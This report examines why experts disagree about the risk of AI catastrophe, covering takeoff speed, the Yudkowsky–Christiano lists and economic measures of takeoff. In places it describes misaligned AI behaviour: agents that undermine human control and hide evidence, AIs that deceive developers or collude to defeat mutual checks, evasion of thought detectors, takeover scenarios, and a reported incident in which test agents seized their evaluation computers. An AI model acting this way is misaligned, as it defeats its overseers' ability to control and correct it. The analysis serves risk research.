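# Takeoff Speed and the Other Cruxes in the Disagreement over AI Risk

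## The disagreement and what counts as a crux

An AI catastrophe is an event in which advanced artificial intelligence kills humanity or permanently takes control of its future. People who study this risk put its probability anywhere from a fraction of a percent to near certainty, and they have argued about why they disagree since at least 2008. Their most common explanation is that people who expect AI to surpass human abilities quickly also expect disaster, while those who expect slower progress are less worried. Since 2022, several researchers have tried to check such explanations by listing, mapping or measuring the beliefs behind the disagreement.

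### Terms and headline probabilities

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals other than those its developers and users intend. Misalignment can arise from ordinary training. Developers train AI agents with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human feedback, argues in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that this training could lead agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence, in pursuit of goals that merely correlate with the score.

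An existential catastrophe is an event that wipes out humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential, which could happen even if people survive. The route most often in dispute is an AI takeover. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) describes this as a situation where AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots" as humans do today, and where anyone trying to stop them would have as much hope as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Insiders call their best guess at the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cautions that there is no scientific way to determine this probability.

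The pessimists, at the high end, think catastrophe is the likely outcome on the present course. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and Nate Soares, its president. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also its thesis. A New York Times profile, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), opens with the reporter's first meeting with Yudkowsky, who put the chance that AI would kill the reporter at 99.5%. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reported that Soares puts the chance that humanity has less than ten years left at above 50%. Soares's lower number doesn't necessarily mean he holds a milder view, because it covers only the next ten years, while Yudkowsky's has no time limit.

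Moderates take the risk seriously but think catastrophe is less likely than not. Christiano has long been their standard example. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he put the expected loss from misaligned AI at 10% to 20% of human potential. In 2022, answering Yudkowsky, he wrote that his estimate of the risk of humanity losing control this way was "more like 20% than 99.99%". In a 2023 post, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, according to the summary in the Longterm Wiki.

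Christiano's recent estimates have deadlines, and they are alarming. In September 2026 he estimated a 4% risk over the next year and 15% over the next three. The three-year figure is most of the 22% he had once given with no deadline. In November he told an interviewer that the coming year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. In his lectures that month he said that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would make a takeover something like a coin flip. He hopes for much better odds because he does not expect developers to take the fastest route, so he still fits the definition of a moderate, though less clearly than in 2022.

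Other moderates have moved less. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has focused his career on the risk of catastrophic misalignment, but according to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he finds no existing argument strong enough to make him expect it by default. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported estimates of 10% to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for things going "really, really badly". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

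Hardly any two of these numbers estimate the same thing. Some concern extinction, and others a loss of control that people might survive. Some cover a year, and others all of the future. Christiano's even odds assume a policy that he does not expect anyone to follow exactly. Hubinger's and Soares's figures are about the most comparable pair on the public record, since both concern the end of humanity within ten years. Hubinger's is "over 10%" and Soares's is "better than even". Christiano told his lecture audience that no quantitative model or reference class of similar events can settle such a figure, so any number is someone's subjective opinion. This makes it more useful to know which other opinions the number depends on.

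### Why suspicion falls on takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from having a modest effect on the world to far exceeding human abilities. It differs from timelines, which concern when that transition begins. Someone can expect powerful AI very soon but a slow takeoff, or a sudden takeoff after a long wait. People measure takeoff in several ways, including by economic output, and do not always say which measure they mean.

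The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* sets out the case for treating speed as the root of the disagreement. If takeoff is slow, everyone can see that something dangerous is happening before the danger becomes extreme. Researchers can test systems a little below human level and learn from what goes wrong, and governments have time to act. If takeoff is fast, there is little warning, and the whole theory of how to align such a system has to be worked out beforehand, without trial and error. The post also gives reasons to think that speed and risk are less closely connected than this suggests. In a slow takeoff, companies and states compete and nobody has much control over the outcome, whereas a fast one leaves a single developer in charge, who might conceivably do everything right.

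The argument about speed is older than most of the technology. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on a blog. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventions building on one another over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky expected the transition to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on what counts as the start. Christiano defended the gradualist side in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. His main argument was that before anyone can build an impressive machine, someone could have built a slightly less impressive one, which would already have changed a good deal.

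Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in late 2021, over several posts and chat logs. Yudkowsky replied that progress can be smooth on some graph and still come as a shock. Astral Codex Ten illustrates his point with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 yields a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society. Their views partly overlapped, since Christiano expected a gradual takeoff but still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

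The debate had two famous representatives. One expected a fast takeoff and near-certain doom, while the other leaned towards a slower takeoff and a risk of about 20%. Their disagreement about takeoff speed need not have caused their disagreement about risk, although it was natural to assume it did, because two people can differ on many things that don't explain their dispute.

### Cruxes, double cruxes and conditional gaps

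A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's view on the question in dispute. Suppose two friends are going to a wedding, and she wants to take the train while he wants to drive. She has heard that roadworks have closed the motorway, but he believes the crews finished last week. Each would switch on learning that the other was right about the road, so they can settle the argument by checking a traffic report. Whether the motorway is open is a crux for each of them. Because they share it, it is also a double crux, a term from the Center for Applied Rationality, a California nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques.

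The friends also disagree about whether the road or the railway has the better scenery, but this isn't a crux, because settling it wouldn't change how either of them wants to travel. If he has a cello to carry and would drive whatever the roadworks, then the state of the motorway is a crux only for her, and the traffic report will end the argument only if it changes her mind. Yudkowsky and Christiano certainly disagreed about takeoff, but whether takeoff is a crux for either of them is a separate question.

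Some writers use "crux" more strictly. An undated wiki page, *List of disagreements in AI safety*, reserves "cruxes" for the smallest set of basic questions whose answers determine all the others. The page adds that many of the disputes seem to come down to differences of intuition, which are hard to examine from outside, and cites a colleague's suspicion that some are only confusions about definitions. The looser sense is more practical, since a belief can change someone's mind without being fundamental. In that sense, the blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, points to what looks like "a key crux for many people". In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI took over the computers running their evaluation. Christiano thinks that a similar incident with a much more capable model could escalate beyond recovery, and thezvi doubts that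 most people believe this.

Christiano's change of mind shows how hard it is to identify a crux from shifts in someone's opinions. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. He now thinks that once AI fully automates AI research, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the past decade has, though he calls the evidence very uncertain. His estimate of near-term risk has also risen, and he says such speed would make alignment harder and the stakes of failure higher. This suggests that takeoff speed is a crux for him, but in the same statement he also says he is alarmed because misaligned behaviour, once a theoretical worry, has been observed in recent incidents. Both beliefs changed, and we can't tell from his estimate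 how much each contributed. His picture of takeoff may also have changed less than it seems, since thezvi finds it remarkably close, "except for the timing", to what Christiano might have said in 2016.

A cleaner test is to ask how much the two sides would still disagree about the risk if they assumed the same answer to the suspected crux. This remaining disagreement is the conditional gap. Suppose Ruth thinks a fast takeoff is 80% likely and Sam thinks it is 20% likely, but both put the chance of catastrophe at 90% after a fast takeoff and 10% after a slow one. Ruth's overall risk is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, and Sam's is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. The conditional gap is zero because they would agree on the risk if they knew how fast takeoff would be, so takeoff speed explains their whole disagreement.

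Suppose their beliefs about takeoff stay the same, but Ruth now puts catastrophe at 90% after a fast takeoff and 80% after a slow one, while Sam says 30% and 10%. Their overall figures become 88% and 14%. They would still be 60 points apart if both assumed a fast takeoff and 70 points apart if both assumed a slow one, so most of their disagreement is about something other than takeoff speed.

Christiano's older figures allow a rough calculation of the same kind. He gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three and put the loss of control at about 20%. Even if all of that 20% came from fast-takeoff futures, his risk given a fast takeoff could not exceed 60% (0.2 divided by one third), whereas Yudkowsky was nearly certain. Christiano gave the two figures on different occasions and was not answering this question, so the bound is only a rough guide. It still suggests that much of the gap between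 them would have remained even if they had agreed about speed.

Other assumptions remove almost all of the disagreement but do little to explain it. In the 2021 interview, Christiano said that if people definitely got alignment as wrong as possible, he would expect to lose close to 100% of human potential. He and Yudkowsky therefore nearly agree about what would happen if alignment failed. But whether it will fail is more or less the question they began with. A useful crux is a belief earlier in the argument that two people could investigate without first settling the final outcome.

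### The inventories, and the two gaps they address

A crux inventory is any list, map or set of measured questions that tries to say which beliefs a disagreement rests on. Researchers have built four kinds:

- Lists set out, claim by claim, where people agree and disagree; the wiki page is one, with takeoff as a heading among several.
- Maps draw the hypotheses behind AI risk as a diagram, with arrows to show which beliefs bear on which.
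- Premise probabilities break the argument for catastrophe into steps and attach a number to each, so that readers can see at which step their own numbers part from the author's.
- Elicited forecasts come from asking people on both sides for probabilities on specific questions, and for how far each answer would move their overall estimate.

These inventories cover different disagreements. One is between pessimists such as Yudkowsky and moderates such as Christiano in 2022, all of whom think the danger is serious enough to work on. Another is between people who are concerned about AI risk and skeptics, as one forecasting study called participants who put the risk of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 at around 1% or far less. Someone who puts the risk at 20% would argue for less concern in the first disagreement and more in the second.

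A moderate who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% is 19 percentage points from a skeptic at 1% and nearly 80 from a pessimist at 99%. Measured as a ratio, however, the gap with the skeptic is larger. The moderate thinks catastrophe is 20 times as likely as the skeptic does, and 200 times as likely as someone at 0.1% does, while the pessimist's figure is only about five times the moderate's. There is no reason to expect the same beliefs to explain both gaps. A list of one alarmed researcher's disagreements with another can help explain why Christiano's view differs from Yudkowsky's, but it may leave out the very claims a skeptic rejects, because the two researchers agree on them. Likewise, takeoff speed might divide the pessimists from the moderates even if forecasters found that it hardly divides the concerned from the skeptics.

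## Lists of agreements and disagreements

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with at least the breadth of human ability, will kill everyone. Christiano replied the same month with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. Both lists concern the disagreement between pessimists and moderates, not their disagreement with skeptics.

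### Yudkowsky's list

Yudkowsky calls his list a poorly organised set of "individual rants" and says he published it only because he had failed several times to write a better one. Before the numbered items, he says he doesn't think alignment is impossible in principle. He writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He also doesn't demand perfect safety, and would accept a powerful AGI that had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

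He also takes orthogonality and instrumental convergence for granted. Orthogonality is the claim that an AI can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give an AI a reason to gain power and resist shutdown. He says readers who don't accept these claims need a different introduction.

The 43 items fall into six groups:

| Group | Items | Subject |
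|---|---|---|
| A | 1–9 | Why the problem is deadly and nobody can avoid it |
| B.1 | 10–15 | The leap from safe training to dangerous use |
| B.2 | 16–24 | Why training an AI on a goal doesn't give it that goal |
| B.3 | 25–33 | Why people can't check what an AI is thinking |
| B.4 | 34–36 | Other schemes that he expects to fail |
| C | 37–43 | The state of the AI safety field |

In group A, Yudkowsky argues that AI won't stop at human ability. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, surpassed all human knowledge of the game after about a day (item 1). A capable enough AI could overpower humanity without relying on human infrastructure (2). Developers therefore have to get alignment right on the first critical try, the first time an AI is capable enough that misalignment could cause irreversible disaster (3). Holding back only delays the danger, because he expects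 five more actors to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first actor gaining that ability (4). His solution would be a "pivotal act", in which someone uses an aligned AGI to stop everyone else from building a deadly one (6). His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that run AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it to show roughly how much power such an act would take.

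In Group B, he explains why he expects present methods to fail at producing an AGI that could do this safely. Natural selection shaped humans only for reproductive success, yet humans don't pursue it as a goal, so he doubts that training an AI on a goal will make the AI want it (16). He doesn't think looking inside the AI solves the problem either. If developers train it against a detector of hostile thoughts, they partly teach it to have hostile thoughts that the detector misses (27). If they set two AIs to check each other, sufficiently intelligent ones could make a deal that harms humanity (35).

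Takeoff speed takes up very little of Yudkowsky's list. Only item 15 is mainly about fast capability gains. He thinks such gains are likely and might break many safeguards at about the same time. In item 1 he adds that events won't necessarily move slowly enough for people to react. He gives far more room to generalization, which is how well what an AI learned in training carries over to new situations. In items 10 to 12 he discusses how developers must train an AI where its mistakes are survivable and then rely on it where they aren't. In items 21 and 22 he argues that once an AI's abilities start to carry over widely, they will carry over further than its alignment does, an idea others call the sharp left turn.

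All seven items in group C are about people. Yudkowsky says the field of AI safety is making no real progress and couldn't recognise progress if it happened, so a billion dollars of new funding would mostly produce noise (38). He also says that there is no plan for survival, and that a world that was going to survive would have had one decades ago (42).

Yudkowsky doesn't give all the numbered points equal weight. He writes that "practically all of the real lethality" comes from item 3, the single critical try. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”*, by another writer who found the original too long and disorganised, sorts the same points under new headings, including one for why people need to solve alignment at all and one for alignment techniques.

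### Christiano's reply

Christiano wrote his reply in what he called "the same rambling style" and stated most of his disagreements without arguing for them. He explained in the discussion below the post that he began with the agreements partly so that nobody would think he was saying everything was fine.

He agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that this could look like an abrupt coup with little opportunity for resistance. People usually solve technical problems by trial and error, but developers can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so he expects nothing to force them to solve it until it is too late. He also says that no current plan for aligning AI is particularly likely to work without a lot of changes.

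Some of the agreements concern takeoff. Christiano thinks most intellectuals wildly overestimate how long AI will take to go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it beyond recognition. He expects years rather than decades, with a real chance of months, and adds that this makes alignment harder. One reader took the whole post to be gradualist until Christiano clarified his view. By that reader's account, Christiano expected a fairly long wait before AI had a large impact, with about a 40% chance of that impact by 2040, and rapid change afterwards. Christiano is the standard representative of slow takeoff, but by this measure his takeoff is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's.

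The two men also doubt that society would cope well. Christiano agrees that there may be no consensus about the danger until AI systems already pose a serious risk each year, and that even with a consensus, the world's response might be totally unproductive. A policy of not building powerful AI would need a kind of international coordination that has often failed in easier cases. In 2019 he thought humanity had a 50-50 chance of rising to a new challenge with very high stakes, and the Covid pandemic lowered his confidence.

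### Sorting the disagreements

The table below puts each of Christiano's 27 disagreements under one main heading, based on the claim he most wants Yudkowsky to revise. The classification was made for this report. Where Christiano mainly objects to Yudkowsky's confidence, track record or engagement with other people's work, the disagreement is listed under evidence and reasoning.

| Main heading | Christiano's items | Number |
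|---|---|---|
| Economic takeoff: whether weaker AI transforms research and the economy first | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| Generalization: whether abilities, alignment and experimental lessons carry over to stronger systems | 1, 9, 10, 15, 16, 18 | 6 |
| AI help with alignment research | 5, 7, 19 | 3 |
| Society's response | 6, 26 | 2 |
| Quality of evidence and reasoning | 8, 11, 12, 13, 14, 17, 27 | 7 |
| Other | 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 25 | 6 |

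On takeoff, Christiano expects weaker AI to change the world before stronger AI can seize it. Yudkowsky often describes an AI that wipes out humanity with nanotechnology (machines built molecule by molecule). Christiano replies that by the time such an AI exists, other AIs will either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research (2). He doubts that AIs would hide their abilities until they could strike, because developers constantly train them to do impressive things, so people will already have seen a slightly less impressive system (3). He also expects AI to get better at improving itself gradually, by doing research much as humans do, with no crucial threshold (4).

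The items on generalization are more varied. Christiano sees no foreseeable way of building AI that would require alignment to survive one big jump in intelligence, since developers can keep training a system as it gradually becomes more intelligent (9). He thinks Yudkowsky relies too much on the comparison with natural selection and that animal breeding is a better one. If people bred humans to be friendly and accept correction, he thinks these traits would probably hold across the present range of human behaviour, though they might well break down far beyond it (18). He accepts that there is only one critical try but thinks researchers can learn from experiments before it (1). For example, Yudkowsky argues that an AI that deceives its developers will hide other problems from them, and Christiano answers that researchers can study deception in advance. He argues that if they fail to solve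 it, everyone dies anyway, and if they succeed, they can study the problems it was hiding (16).

Christiano's third group of objections concerns help from AI. He believes AI systems will be able to suggest ideas, spot flaws in them and propose fixes well before they are catastrophically dangerous. He also expects that by the time they can double the pace of AI research, they can greatly speed up alignment research too (7). In that case nobody would need a pivotal act, because aligned AIs could lower the risk in many smaller ways, such as by convincingly demonstrating the danger (5). Yudkowsky objects that humans couldn't check an AI's contributions. Christiano replies that in virtually every field, checking work is much easier than producing it (19).

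Only two disagreements are mainly about society. Christiano thinks it is unrealistic for an AI developer to gain overwhelming power and use it just to restrict computers, since governments would see this as a threat to their existence and respond strongly. He thinks ordinary policy influence is more likely to succeed, and puts its chances well above Yudkowsky's estimate of humanity's overall chance of survival (6). He also doubts that a world must have Yudkowsky's kind of plan to survive (26). By contrast, at least six of the 19 agreements concern how people would recognise the danger or act on it.

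The largest group of disagreements concerns evidence. Yudkowsky's institute tried and failed to find a mathematical description of an AI that would let people shut it down. Christiano considers this weak evidence that the task is unworkable, because society has put very little total effort into alignment and the institute would probably fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve (11). He cites two of Yudkowsky's past predictions that look bad to him. One was that physicists would be wrong about the Higgs boson, and the other was that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry (12). He also thinks Yudkowsky is unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, and mostly ignorant of the field's current state (14).

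Most of the remaining items are about what AI minds will be like and whether people can use one AI to keep another in check. Christiano gives roughly even odds that developers can build competitive systems by training them to imitate human thought, which Yudkowsky had more or less ruled out (20). He also thinks AIs might be less alien than Yudkowsky expects (22) and could become superhuman researchers before superhuman manipulators (25).

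Several items would also fit under other headings. In item 7, for instance, Christiano is talking about AI's help with alignment, but he draws a conclusion about takeoff. He says fast self-improvement need not lead quickly to disaster, because the same AIs would also be speeding up alignment research. The item goes under AI help because a person could accept everything he says there about speed and still think AI would be useless for alignment.

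Item 10 is about Yudkowsky's strong expectation of sharp capability gains. It goes under generalization because the dispute is over a sudden leap in what an AI can do and over Yudkowsky's analogy with the evolution of primates, not over economic output. In the same item, Christiano says that Yudkowsky is probably wrong about takeoff speeds too, but that he finds Yudkowsky's claims about hard thresholds much less plausible than his views on takeoff.

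Item 8 has the opposite problem. Its subject is generalization, but its objection is to Yudkowsky's reasoning. Christiano says that many of Yudkowsky's points about generalization are roughly right, but that the reasoning is too sloppy to support conclusions several steps later.

Moving items 7 and 10 to economic takeoff would raise that category's count from three to five. A generous coder could also add item 9, where Christiano assumes that intelligence will grow gradually, and item 22, where he expects AI to transform the world before it understands much that humans don't. Economic takeoff would then account for seven of the 27 items (26%) instead of three (11%). The result also depends on how broad the categories are. A later reviewer of Christiano's post divided its disagreements into just three kinds, one of which was takeoff speeds.

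### Item-by-item replies

Rohin Shah went through Christiano's items in a comment below the post and said he would have actively agreed with almost all of them even if he hadn't known who wrote them. He had reservations about four of the disagreements, three of which are under generalization in the table above. He had no confident view on the primate analogy (10) and wasn't sure what would happen if people bred humans for friendliness (18). He also suspected that Christiano had misread Yudkowsky on whether an AI could learn to build nanotechnology by practising on safer tasks (15). Shah understood Yudkowsky to mean that such an AI would either remain too weak for the job or acquire a general core of intelligence and kill everyone when someone set it to work. Shah didn't object to any of the three takeoff items.

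Shah's fourth reservation concerned Christiano's claim that AI would make human work on alignment obsolete well before it needed a superhuman understanding of the world (22). Shah thought this was a high bar. Christiano agreed and marked the words as retracted, though he still thought AI's contribution might be large compared with the human one.

Other readers questioned the takeoff items. One thought the most dangerous AI would come from research into systems more like the human brain than today's language models. He thought this research might produce an AI that could destroy the world within a couple of years of becoming the centre of attention, or possibly immediately, so he found Christiano's gradualism "not so reassuring". Another pointed out that the slightly less impressive systems Christiano expects to see first might not look any closer to disaster than the alarming advances people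 have already seen. Both doubted that people would learn enough from weaker systems in time, though neither disputed that those systems would come before stronger ones.

A third reader disagreed with both lists about how society would respond to AI. Governments' early responses to Covid ranged from very incompetent, as in the United States, to quite competent, as in Taiwan. He inferred from this range that there was a decent chance of a fairly productive response to AI, and that efforts to improve the response could make a big difference.

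In August 2022, *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* reported how far eight of Shah's colleagues on the alignment team agreed with each argument on Yudkowsky's longer list, along with their comments. They answered anonymously and spoke only for themselves. One clear disagreement was over the pivotal act. A team member explained in the discussion that most of them thought survival was unlikely to require a discrete, world-changing action by a small group, and that they also disliked the idea on normative grounds. Christiano had also rejected pivotal acts.

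The team sorted each row of its tables from agreement to disagreement, so that no column represents one person. This keeps the eight members' answers anonymous while still showing how opinion divides on each argument. But readers cannot tell which opinions the same people hold. If four members expected fast capability gains and four thought the field was making no progress, the tables would not show whether these were the same four people.

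The posts that link to *AGI Ruin* include at least three more lists of disagreements with Yudkowsky, written between January 2023 and September 2024. One reviewer of Christiano's post judged, without citing a survey, that most people working on the problem were and still are closer to Christiano where the two men disagree.

### A joint statement

In November 2025, five writers from two opposed camps listed what they agree on in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both camps had published widely read essays that April. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances to superintelligence within a few years. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, both computer scientists, had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would spread through society much as earlier technologies did.

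The statement, published in Asterisk Magazine, begins with their differences, which are mostly about takeoff. The *AI 2027* team expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, perhaps to the point of building Dyson swarms, which are vast arrays of solar collectors around a star. They expect progress to be continuous but to accelerate rapidly around the time that AIs automate AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect economic growth, but they expect it to be gradual, year by year, as it has been with earlier innovations.

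Much of the agreement is about policy. According to an AI-generated abstract of Kapoor and colleagues' statement, both sides accept that alignment remains unsolved, so developers can't rely on training alone to make AI safe. Both sides want to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own, make developers open their work to independent auditors, and help governments track what the industry is doing. They also want to prevent AI from improving itself unmonitored and to encourage useful AI to spread through the economy.

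This shows that people can disagree sharply about takeoff and still want the same precautions. For these five, takeoff speed isn't a crux for whether to audit AI companies. It could still be a crux for how likely they think a catastrophe is, since someone might support audits whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%. The statement also doesn't mean that the two views are converging. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*, and why people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another.

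### What a count leaves out

A count of disagreements doesn't measure how much each one matters. The three takeoff items are 11% of Christiano's list, but they could account for almost none of his difference with Yudkowsky or for most of it. Christiano warns that most of his 27 items play no part in his central hopes for alignment (21). Those hopes are alternatives to one another, so he can be wrong about several of them and still expect to survive. It is just as hard to infer someone's probability of catastrophe from the claims they agree with. Shah endorsed nearly everything in a post that gives AI "a good chance" of disempowering humanity, yet, according to Wiblin, he doesn't expect catastrophic misalignment by default.

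The items also overlap. Christiano introduces item 3 as a factor behind item 2, item 9 as a particular case of item 8, and item 14 as an example of item 13. If each pair counted once, there would be 24 disagreements, only two of them about takeoff. He could equally have split his long item on AI help into three or four. Such choices change the percentages even if the underlying disagreement stays the same.

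Each author also decided what to include. Yudkowsky left out the case for orthogonality and instrumental convergence, so a reader who rejects those ideas won't find that disagreement in his list. Christiano says that a report by the Alignment Research Center, which he founded, describes at least ten difficulties as serious as the 20 or so technical ones in Yudkowsky's list, and that about half of the difficulties in the report are missing from that list. Christiano often has to guess what Yudkowsky believes, and Shah declined to endorse these guesses because he didn't know Yudkowsky's thinking well enough.

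Published lists leave out some disagreements. One researcher commented on Christiano's post that he had privately written down his own objections to Yudkowsky, and that many matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked why he had kept them private. Other commenters answered that Yudkowsky's condescension had made people reluctant to disagree with him in public. The joint statement has a different bias, because its five authors were looking for claims they could all sign.

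The two lists from 2022 lack the conditional estimates that matter most for the question of takeoff. Yudkowsky doesn't say how likely he would consider catastrophe if he expected a slow takeoff, and Christiano doesn't say how much more worried he would be if he expected sharp capability gains. Without those numbers, readers can't work out from the lists how much the two men's risk estimates would differ if they agreed about takeoff.

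## Economic takeoff speed

There are at least four ways to measure economic takeoff speed, and the same future can be slow by one measure and fast by another. This makes it harder to tell how much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano comes from their views on takeoff speed.

### Four measures

The best-known test comes from Christiano's 2018 essay. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would mean growth about six times the usual rate of roughly 3%, at which output takes about 23 years to double. Christiano chose output because he considers it a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones.

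Another approach is to count the years it takes annual GDP growth to rise from one rate to another. Tom Davidson gives the example of 5% to 30% in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. This is easy to measure, but AI might improve explosively and still have little effect on GDP for some time because of bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy.

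Davidson therefore prefers to measure what AI can do. He measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run a copy for every worker the AI would replace, but nobody has to adopt it. At the 20% mark, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. One success such as driverless cars could be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world.

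In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff from a later starting point, human-level AI, to superintelligence. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, he calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Davidson guesses that the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence will take less than a year. He focuses on the period before human-level AI because he thinks people disagree more about it.

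| Measure | What it compares | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's test | Four-year and one-year doublings of world output | A complete four-year doubling comes first | The one-year doubling comes first |
| Growth thresholds | Time from 5% to 30% annual growth | No agreed line; several years or more | No agreed line; months |
| Davidson's measure | Time from AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI able to automate all | No agreed line; over 10 years is the slowest fifth of his forecast | No agreed line; under 10 months is the fastest fifth |
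| Bostrom's measure | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence | Decades or centuries | Minutes to days |

The labels can mislead. Davidson's median forecast on his own measure is three years, which many people would call slow. The Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares a takeoff at that speed to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

### How the measures can disagree

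Suppose that at the start of 2030 AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and that two years later it could automate all of them. Superintelligence follows in the middle of 2032. The AI companies use their best systems mainly for their own research, and other firms are slow to adopt them. If world output is 100 at the start of 2030, it might grow like this:

| Year | Growth | Output at the end of the year |
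|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3% | 103 |
| 2031 | 5% | 108 |
| 2032 | 12% | 121 |
| 2033 | 18% | 143 |
| 2034 | 25% | 179 |
| 2035 | 30% | 232 |
| 2036 | 100% | 465 |

This takeoff is slow on Christiano's test, because output more than doubles between the start of 2032 and the end of 2035, before it doubles within one year in 2036. Growth takes four years to rise from 5% to 30%. On Davidson's measure takeoff lasts two years, which is faster than his median, and on Bostrom's it lasts six months, which is moderate. Most of the four-year doubling happens after superintelligence exists. Growth has not exceeded 5% by the time AI can do all cognitive work, so anyone waiting for unusual growth figures as a warning would not have seen them by then.

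Suppose that AI advances exactly as before but firms adopt it sooner, so that output doubles in 2033. Output grows by only about 25% over the previous four years, so takeoff counts as fast on Christiano's test. The test therefore partly measures how quickly people put AI to use.

The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes a similar point. If AI's share of the economy starts out tiny, it can grow gradually for years and hardly affect total output until just before it dominates. A commenter on the post estimated how fast AI output could grow before takeoff no longer counted as slow. Suppose AI can replace human labour perfectly and its output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a single year when AI goes from producing as much as humans do to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI has grown from almost nothing to match human output, so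 with a little human growth the economy has already doubled once. Takeoff is then just slow enough to pass the test, and would fail it if AI output grew much faster.

### Why a slow takeoff might be safer

People who favour a slow takeoff expect it to bring earlier warnings, more chances to correct mistakes, AI that can help with safety research, and a world in which no single system can overpower the rest. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* attributes this view to OpenAI and finds the case for it stronger than many people in AI safety seem to assume, but each part of that case is open to dispute.

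If AI spends years transforming the economy before it can overpower anyone, people should notice. Christiano expected very powerful AI to arrive in a world where strange things were already happening and most people were probably alarmed. Yudkowsky rejected this in their exchange about the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He thought weaker AI would barely raise economic output because regulation and slow institutions hold new technology back. He said researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay was bureaucratic. He also doubted that people would respond usefully to a warning.

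Growth could also come late because AI companies may put their best systems to work on AI research before those systems spread through the economy. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that humanity could pass a point of no return before growth accelerates. In 2026, AI use inside the laboratories is running ahead of its effect elsewhere. In a chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

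Growth could lag for only a limited time. Davidson has estimated only about a 15% chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it first becomes able to disempower humanity. That sum corresponds to automating about 6% of cognitive tasks. He expects that even if the leading companies kept their AI for research, others would sell theirs. Warnings can also come from sources other than growth figures. Christiano was alarmed in 2026 partly by misaligned behaviour in recent incidents, which had no visible effect on GDP.

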